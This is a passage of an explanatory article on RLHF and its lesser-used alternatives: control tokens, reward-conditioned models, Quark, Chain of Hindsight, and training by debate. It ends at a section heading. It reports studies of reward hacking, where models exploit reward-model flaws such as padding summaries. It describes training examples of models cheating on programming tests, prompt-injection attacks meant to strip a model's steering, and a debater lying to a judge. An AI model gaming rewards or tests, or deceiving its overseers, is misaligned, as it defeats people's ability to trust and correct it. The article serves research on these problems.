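# Alternatives to RLHF that stayed niche: control tokens, debate, process supervision, pretraining with human feedback and SteerLM

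## How RLHF works and how AI developers came to share it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Human raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output the raters would pick, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Between 2020 and 2024, the leading developers of language models settled on RLHF to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. They usually trained the model on supervised examples first.

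Five alternatives to RLHF also use human judgement, but none became standard. With control tokens, developers label training text by kind or quality so that a user can later ask for the good kind. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In process supervision, people mark every step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Pretraining with human feedback brings human preferences into the first and largest stage of training. With SteerLM, people rate responses on several scales, and users can then choose the level they want on each.

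### The steps after pretraining

A developer first pretrains a language model to predict text, running it over a huge body of writing and adjusting its weights to give more probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) calls the resulting model a document generator. It may continue a question with an answer, or with five more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

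Post-training covers everything a developer does to the model after pretraining. RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with ordinary next-token prediction. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out the limits of imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The training loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and it trains the model to imitate careless demonstrations as well as good ones.

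Next comes the reward model. The SFT model writes two or more responses to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a model that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the choices. It works like chess ratings, in that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

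$$\Pr(\text{rater picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 is a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that raters choose the first response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters φ that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

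$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y_w* is the response the rater preferred and *y_l* the one the rater turned down. Only differences enter the loss, so the scores have no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues simply shifted them until the human demonstrations averaged zero. They asked raters to rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The target is a noisy one. Two of their raters agreed about 73% of the time; the reward model matched raters' choices about 72% of the time, and about 70% for raters whose choices had played no part in its training.

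In the last step the reward model stands in for the rater. The language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This is on-policy learning, meaning that the model learns from samples of its own current output and not from a fixed dataset. Developers do not maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, π_ref:

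$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

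### What the training aims at

The objective has an exact solution, which both Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β), and *Z(x)* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the short proof. Solving the formula for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives β log *Z(x)* − β KL(π‖π*) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the second term reaches its maximum of zero, which happens exactly when π equals π*.

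Lowering β increases the reward model's influence and lets the trained model move further from the original SFT model. For example, if the SFT model gives two replies equally often and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, then with β at 10 the optimal model gives the higher-scoring reply about 10% more often than the other. With β at 1, the ratio is about 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 to 1, so the weaker reply almost never appears. Without the penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

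They read the formula as showing that RLHF resembles Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Choosing a target distribution and finding a way to reach it are therefore separate problems. Reinforcement learning is one way to reach it, generating many responses and discarding the bad ones is another, and control tokens can be read as a third. A response with zero probability under the original model keeps zero probability at the optimum, however highly the reward model would score it.

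Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, so the formula is idealised. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen distance from the original model. They give a higher reward-model score at the same distance, but no more of what people actually want.

### When the score and the goal come apart

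Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Stiennon and colleagues measured the problem early, in a system that summarised Reddit posts. They trained a range of models against one reward model, with weaker and stronger KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but past a certain point the raters' approval fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. They also found a specific flaw that a model could exploit by padding its summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

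In a cleaner test at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half, as reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained the assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other because the assistant was learning that particular model's quirks.

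### RLAIF, DPO and RLVR

Developers have since changed parts of the recipe, and three of the changes matter for what follows.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Constitutional AI*. They had a model compare pairs of responses to harmful prompts against short written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

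Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so DPO can train the language model directly on preference pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a numerical answer with the known solution. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced RLVR as a final stage after SFT and preference tuning. The method only works where someone can write such a checker.

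DPO and RLVR both spread fast, partly because each takes a component out of the pipeline instead of adding one.

### How the recipe spread

RLHF started with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on both. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds per pair. Feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions was enough to solve many of the tasks, and about an hour of human time taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious reward function. From the start, much of the method's appeal was that people can recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor define.

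By 2020 OpenAI had extended the method to language. Its summarisation team released nearly 65,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries from the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and labelling the training data took thousands of hours.

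InstructGPT followed in March 2022 and extended the method from one task to the range of prompts OpenAI's customers wrote. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

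Anthropic published its own version a month later, in a paper by Bai and colleagues. It skipped the stage of human-written demonstrations and updated the reward model and the assistant roughly every week on fresh comparisons. Its two larger models, at 13 and 52 billion parameters, did no worse on tests after this training and improved on many, while the smaller models did worse. Large developers had not yet settled on one way to build an assistant in the spring of 2022. The paper contrasts Anthropic's approach with that of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, whose developers used no reinforcement learning and collected absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

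ChatGPT did much to establish RLHF as the method AI developers shared. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and said it was trained with the InstructGPT method, with slight differences in data collection. Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, published within weeks, used an AI model instead of people to rate responses for harmlessness but kept the rest of the method.

In July 2023, Meta described the same pipeline in detail, and on a much larger scale, in *Llama 2*. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after noticing that the SFT model's samples were often as good as what its annotators wrote, and focused on collecting comparisons instead. It gathered over 1.4 million of them in weekly batches, trained two reward models (one for helpfulness and one for safety), and produced five successive RLHF versions of the model. Meta says it chose binary comparisons mainly to get a wide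 variety of prompts, and that other schemes deserve consideration, but it left them for future work.

### The stack in 2026

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a field that began with RLHF and widened into a broader set of post-training techniques. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, gives the order as pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning, and adds that projects aimed at reasoning or agents often skip preference tuning. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline.

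Individual model reports fit that picture, with variations. SFT datasets have grown: *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained in English and Korean, lists 2.9 million instruction examples and 4.6 million reasoning examples, compared with InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving straight from SFT to RLVR, with no RLHF stage, on the grounds that a program can check every prompt in the training set. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage for open-ended quality that no program can check, but that stage used no new human raters. Its reward came from an openly available reward model and its prompts from a dataset Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, judge that RLHF remains dominant for alignment, while RLVR has brought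 large gains in stepwise reasoning.

None of those three model reports comes from a frontier company, which limits what outsiders can know. *Tulu 3* reported in 2024 that advances in post-training often arrive without the data or recipes behind them. Two years later, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale still found that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and that there is "little transparency about the process".

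The five other methods are "niche" in the sense that researchers published them, and large developers tried some of them, but no public record shows any of them as a standard stage in training leading models. A niche method can still work well, and developers may be using it privately or using parts of it under another name. A technical report that describes a method is good evidence that the developer used it, but leaving the method out is only weak evidence that the developer did not, especially when the report covers post-training in a few paragraphs.

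## Control tokens and reward-conditioned models, from 2017

A control token is a label that developers add to training text so that they can later choose what kind of text the model produces. In this method, called conditional training, each piece of text follows a label such as "positive review" or "high reward". The model trains by ordinary next-token prediction and learns which words tend to follow which label. A user then supplies the label they want, and the model continues from it. Conditional training doesn't require a reward model or reinforcement learning, and bad text can stay in the training set under its own label.

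### Labels for style and source

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, tried the method on about a million movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They split the reviews into 2.8 million sentences and labelled each for sentiment, theme, length, and whether it was professional, personal or descriptive. Some labels came from the site's data, such as the reviewer's rating. Others came from crude rules. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives.

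The trained model mostly followed the labels. Judged by the same rules, every sentence it wrote under the personal label was personal, and 85.7% of those under the descriptive label were descriptive. Human judges shown a "professional" and a "non-professional" sentence could tell which was which only 72.1% of the time. The model also handled label combinations that were missing from its training data. Ficler and Goldberg removed every sentence that was both personal and about the plot, retrained the model, and requested that combination. All of the output was personal and 82.4% of it was about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data.

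As an alternative, they also tested a separate model trained on only the sentences with the right labels. With few labels and plenty of matching text, the separate model predicted reviews better. As they added labels, fewer sentences matched, and the labelled model predicted better because it could learn from all the reviews.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to pretraining in *CTRL*. Their Salesforce model had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 GB of text for about two weeks. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the Horror code and a four-star product review under the Reviews code. Users could add further codes, such as a star rating, or invent a web address whose wording suggested a topic and a date.

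CTRL's labels took almost no work to collect because they came with the text. But most of them record a text's source, which is only loosely related to whether anyone thought the text was good.

### What a label does to the probabilities

Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for a response and *c* for a label. Next-token training pulls the model towards the frequencies in its data, so with enough data and capacity the model's output under label *c* matches *p(y | x, c)*, the distribution of responses that carry the label. Both *p(y | x, c) p(c | x)* and *p(c | x, y) p(y | x)* equal the probability of seeing the response and the label together. Setting them equal gives Bayes' theorem:

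$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its chance of receiving the label, so a response that never receives the label has a new probability of zero.

The RLHF optimum has the same form, with exp(reward/β) in place of the chance of earning the label. The two can still give quite different results. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and raters label a response "good" if its reward is at least 1.

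| | Original model | "Good" label | RLHF, β = 0.5 | RLHF, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with reward 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Response with reward 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Response with reward 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Mean reward | 0.35 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.20 | 1.11 | 2.54 |

The label removes the worst response but treats the other two alike, so the best response is still only one-fifth as likely as the middling one. RLHF with β at 0.5 gets a higher mean reward and stays slightly closer to the original model. It has to do at least as well, because the RLHF optimum is the distribution with the highest mean reward at its distance from the original.

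A stricter label, given only to responses with a reward of exactly 2, would raise the mean reward to 2, but only 5% of the data would carry it, or about 500 of 10,000 sampled responses. In principle, a label could reproduce the RLHF optimum exactly if raters attached it at random with probability exp((reward − 2)/β). With β at 0.5, they would label every response with reward 2, about 14% of those with reward 1 and about 2% of those with reward 0. Less than a tenth of the data would then carry the label, and lowering β would shrink that share towards 5%. With a fixed dataset, stricter labelling therefore leaves the model less text to learn from.

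### Asking for a reward

From 2019, researchers applied the same idea to agents that play games and control robots. Standard reinforcement learning predicts how much reward an action will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving the model the desired reward as an input and having it predict the action. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) presented a working version.

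Their agent starts by playing randomly. It then learns from the recorded episodes to predict the action it took at each step, given a command made up of the reward it went on to collect and the number of steps that took. Poor episodes are also usable, since they correctly show how to get a low score. After training, the agent receives commands at or somewhat above the average of its best episodes, plays again, and trains on the results.

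Srivastava and colleagues compared the method with standard algorithms on four tasks, with 20 runs of each. It clearly won on a task of dodging fireballs in a video game, was much slower at balancing a double pendulum, and had mixed results on the other two. When they held back all reward until the end of an episode, the standard algorithms became unstable, slowed down badly or failed, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance. For a lunar-landing agent, the requested and obtained rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. Simply placing the command next to the other inputs had given very inconsistent results, so the team changed the network to give the command more influence on the output.

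Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, treated reinforcement learning as language modelling. They trained a GPT-style model on recorded play, with three tokens for each time step: the reward still to come, the state of the game, and the action. The user sets a target score, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, where 100 is an expert's score, the model averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, then a leading method for learning from recorded data. On Atari it was competitive in three of four games but far behind in the fourth, Q*bert, where it scored 15 and conservative Q-learning scored 104.

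Chen and colleagues then tested whether using the reward label worked better than imitating only the best episodes. The label made little difference where data was plentiful. Across eight simulated-robot datasets, a model that imitated only the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7, and Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. The label made a large difference on Atari, where they used only 1% of the recorded play. In Breakout, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the top-10% imitator scored 28.5. Labels are most useful when there are too few good examples to learn from on their own, which fits what Ficler and Goldberg found with movie reviews.

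### Luck and coverage

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which asking for a high return (the total reward of an episode) leads to the best behaviour. They start from the Bayes formula above, replacing the response with an action and the label with a return.

The formula cannot separate skill from luck. In a version of one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model asked for a return of 1 always gambles, because only gambles produced a 1 in its data, and it averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would solve the problem here, but in some games no target works. Suppose the recorded player chose a good move 10% of the time and won 90% of those games, and chose a bad move 90% of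 the time and won 10% of those. Each move then accounts for the same number of wins, so a model asked to win picks them equally often and wins half its games, when always choosing the good move would win 90%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average return can fall short of the target:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, α is the share of the data that reaches the target return, and *H* is the number of steps. Given unlimited data, conditioning on the best possible return is optimal if chance plays no part and some of the data reaches that return. When data is limited, coverage becomes the problem even if nothing is random. In one constructed task, the number of episodes needed grows like 10 to the power *H*/2, or about ten billion for 20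 steps.

Standard methods avoid this because they learn from single steps and can join the good opening of one episode to the good ending of another. Methods that condition on whole-episode returns cannot do this in general. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this failure of "trajectory stitching" the central limitation of Decision Transformers.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) addresses the problem of chance with a method called ESPER, which groups episodes so that membership doesn't depend on luck, then conditions on each group's average return. ESPER worked much better than plain return conditioning in games with chance. But it needs a decent model of the environment and adversarial training that is sensitive to its settings, and conditional training was appealing largely because it avoided that kind of complexity.

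Luck should matter less for language models, at least when a fixed reward model scores a single finished response, because the same response always gets the same score. Luck matters more when the labels come from individual raters, who often disagree, or when the outcome depends on what a user or a website does next. Coverage is a problem in all of these settings because the best responses are usually rare.

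### Quark: sample, sort, retrain

One way to address poor coverage is to keep generating new data, as *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) does for language models. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, and a scoring program rates them. Quark sorts the pool of responses by score, divides it into equal groups (five in most of the experiments), and gives each group its own reward token. The model then trains by next-token prediction on all the groups, conditioned on each group's token, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. In the next round, it writes new responses conditioned on the top token, and these join the pool before Quark sorts it again, so the standard for the top group rises as responses improve.

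In the three-response example above, one round under the "good" label raises the best response from 5% of samples to 17%, so the next round has more than three times as many examples of it. Repetition can also correct for some kinds of bad luck. In the game with the good and bad moves, conditioning on a win raises the good move's share from 10% to 50%. If each later round trains only on fresh games, the share rises to 90% and then about 99%. But in the gambling example, a model conditioned on a return of 1 in every round will keep gambling, however many rounds it gets.

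In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic text, using 85,000 prompts and Google's Perspective toxicity score as the reward. They then generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 52% of prompts with the original model, 4.4% after PPO (the usual RLHF algorithm) and 3.5% after Quark. On a different set of creative-writing prompts, the figures were 61%, 4.8% and 1.8%. Quark's text was also more fluent than PPO's by an automatic measure.

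Human judges saw a smaller difference. On the main test prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's as often as the reverse (12% each way), though they more often found Quark's more fluent. In a separate test of steering negative openings towards positive endings, Quark succeeded 46.6% of the time and PPO 43.1%, compared with 18.9% for CTRL, whose labels had been fixed in pretraining.

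Lu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they drew new samples from the original model instead of the updated one, the toxicity rate on their validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. This is strong evidence that repeatedly sampling from the updated model caused much of the reduction in toxicity. Training only on the top group lowered the rate to 1.4% but made the text much less fluent and varied, which is a good reason to keep the worse text and label it.

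Unlike training on a fixed labelled dataset, Quark needs a sampling loop, a scorer and a KL penalty. Compared with PPO, it mainly avoids the extra network that estimates expected reward, along with some delicate tuning. The experiments used GPT-2 with automatic scorers, and Lu and colleagues left rewards based on human preferences for later work.

### Chain of Hindsight: bad and good answers together

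*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) did use human preferences. It put the worse and better responses into one training text, instead of labelling each response and training on it separately. The text contains the question, then "Bad:" and the worse answer, then "Good:" and the better one. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels. When the model is used, it gets the question and the word "Good". The paired answers are often similar, so a model could do well in training by copying. To prevent this, the team hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

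Chain of Hindsight tested its method on models including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using public datasets of human comparisons and 75 hired judges. For summaries, the judges preferred Chain of Hindsight 45.3% of the time and RLHF 30.8% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. For dialogue, they preferred Chain of Hindsight 36.9% of the time and RLHF 23.4%. Chain of Hindsight also beat ordinary conditional fine-tuning with a single label, by 42.3% to 29.6% on summaries.

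In the automatic test of summaries, single-label conditioning came slightly behind RLHF, so Chain of Hindsight's advantage seems to have come from showing the model the two answers side by side. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning in small models but better in larger ones.

It is unclear how far this result applies to RLHF as large developers practise it. Liu and colleagues tuned their own RLHF baseline and trained it on existing comparisons, whereas Meta collected new ones every week as Llama 2 improved. Liu and colleagues name online preference learning as a next step for their own method. They also note that chaining several answers together makes training sequences longer, so they take more compute.

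### Where labels turned up later

Labels have since had several narrower uses. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, argued for them on grounds of openness, because anyone can read a tag such as "not suitable for work", while the reward models behind most assistants are private. Rallio's group at LAION, an open-source AI organisation, released tagged models of 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Rallio also reports that Google used the technique in PaLM 2. A later section covers labels that record human preferences during pretraining.

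MeCo (2025), short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", revived CTRL's use of web addresses. It puts a document's source before the text for most of pretraining and omits it at the end, so that the finished model also works without it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two benefits, more efficient pretraining and the ability to steer the model afterwards, including towards less harmful text.

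Inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced in 2025, reverses the usual procedure by in effect labelling bad behaviour during training and leaving out the label when people use the model. For example, if some training examples show a model cheating on programming tests, the developer adds an instruction to those examples that asks for cheating. Developers hope the model will associate the cheating with the instruction and cheat less without it.

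Reasoning-effort settings are probably the most familiar descendant of control tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, accept a low, medium or high setting in the system prompt. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on examples with a flag that turns extended reasoning on or off. These settings control how much a model reasons before answering, and companies still rely on other training to make the answer good.

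*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses control tokens for safety rules that vary between users. An app for children might need to refuse questions about alcohol or betting that an adult could reasonably ask. The method leaves the language model unchanged and learns a few new token vectors, in practice fewer than ten, for each forbidden topic. An operator switches a rule on by placing its tokens in front of the user's request. To stop the model from refusing everything once the tokens are present, training also penalises any change in its answers to unrelated questions.

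With five tokens per topic, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and 4.3% of those it wasn't. The figures were 99.4% and 7.3% with conventional fine-tuning, and 76.7% and 10.2% with written instructions. When four topics were active at once, the model refused only 44.5% of the forbidden requests with written instructions. With tokens, it refused all of them and wrongly refused 1.8% of the others. Each topic needed about 20,000 trainable parameters, compared with 33.6 million for the fine-tuned version. However, the test conditions were favorable, because the team built the small benchmark itself and the model had only five topics and one stock refusal to learn.

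### A control channel outside the text

An ordinary control token has an awkward weakness, which is that it is just more text. Castillo and colleagues explain the problem with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. With no label, the model has to guess the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average weighted by that guess:

$$\Pr(\text{word}) = \Pr(\text{Reddit})\,\Pr(\text{word} \mid \text{Reddit}) + \Pr(\text{Wikipedia})\,\Pr(\text{word} \mid \text{Wikipedia})$$

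All of these probabilities depend on the preceding text, so whoever writes that text can change which source the model infers. A few Reddit-like sentences may be enough to make the rest of the output sound like Reddit. A label naming the source removes the need to infer it, but if the label is in the same token sequence as everything else, later text can still weaken its effect.

Castillo and colleagues' MANCELLE models process the control signal in a separate part of the network, the encoder. The decoder writes the text and can draw on the encoder's output, but no information flows from the text back into the encoder. The control signal is a list of features that the coming passage should or should not have. To get these features, they ran the training documents through Gemma 3 4B, an existing Google model, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more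 interpretable pieces. They then filtered and grouped the results into 844 features, each with a short description in English.

During pretraining, MANCELLE receives a new set of features for each passage of roughly 256 tokens. The team also spliced documents together to make the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next. This makes the features more useful, so the model is less likely to ignore them. The model also learns to predict the features of the next passage, so it can supply its own when no one is steering it.

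Castillo and colleagues tested the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, by asking it to work particular concepts into its answers and having an AI judge score how well it did. They then let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove the concept from the answer without ruining it. When another language model wrote the attacks, MANCELLE kept 92% of its concept score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary written instruction, kept 26%, and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%.

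A fairer comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, which the team fine-tuned on the same steered conversations. With the concept named in its prompt, Pythia kept 85% under that attack and, before any attack, followed the steering more strongly than MANCELLE did. The gap widened against stronger attackers. One trained by reinforcement learning defeated 21 of Pythia's 47 successfully steered concepts, but only 2 of MANCELLE's 37. The cleanest comparison is between two models of around 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the various prompt attacks, the version with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary version never scored above 0.83.

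The separate channel doesn't make the model more capable. MANCELLE-3B scored 35% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia's 39% and well below Qwen's 57%. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeated data, because they had only 54 billion distinct tokens and went over them almost ten times to reach 500 billion. Even with that repetition, labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

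The protection also covers only attacks made through the text. When the attacker could write directly into the model's internal layers, most of the steering disappeared. Castillo and colleagues add that an attacker might corrupt the features the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to its weights.

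## Training by debate, from 2018

RLHF and control tokens both need a person or program that can tell a good response from a bad one. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can do that unaided, such as judging a long piece of code or a specialist's recommendation. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and both then train on the verdict.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training by debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and both models improve through self-play, practising against copies of themselves as the Go program AlphaZero did.

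Training by debate could reuse much of the RLHF process. Human judges would be too slow to read every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model on their verdicts. After training, the model can also answer questions without an opponent. The main difference from RLHF is that the rater sees an answer together with the best argument another model can make against it.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. A debater who abandons the line to suggest Hawaii loses.

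### The bet on honesty

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model's best strategy is to answer honestly, because an equally capable opponent will expose the flaw in a false answer. The rules also favour the refuting model, which only has to show that one of its opponent's statements is false, whereas competitive debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test and list ways it could fail. For example, the judge may already believe the lie, and people tend to rate an argument more highly when they agree with its conclusion.

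They also worked out how hard a question debate could settle in principle, using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose the judge, *H*, can only do work that takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in a class called P. If one AI model proposes an answer for the judge to check, they can settle the problems in NP, which is roughly a rater's position in RLHF. In a debate about question *q*, the judge can settle whether

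$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge sides with her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

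Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks her for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it again. After about 20 rounds, Alice has to defend a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add up some counts and check whether one number is prime.

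The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. Bob wins here because he can count the primes himself, so he always knows which half is wrong.

Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rather than language. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels from the digit and 48.2% when given four. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

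The liar had to name a digit at the start, and the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies. When the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment provides little evidence about training, because the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move and did not learn from the verdicts. They also could not lie about the pixels, only choose misleading ones.

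### Arguments whose errors nobody can find

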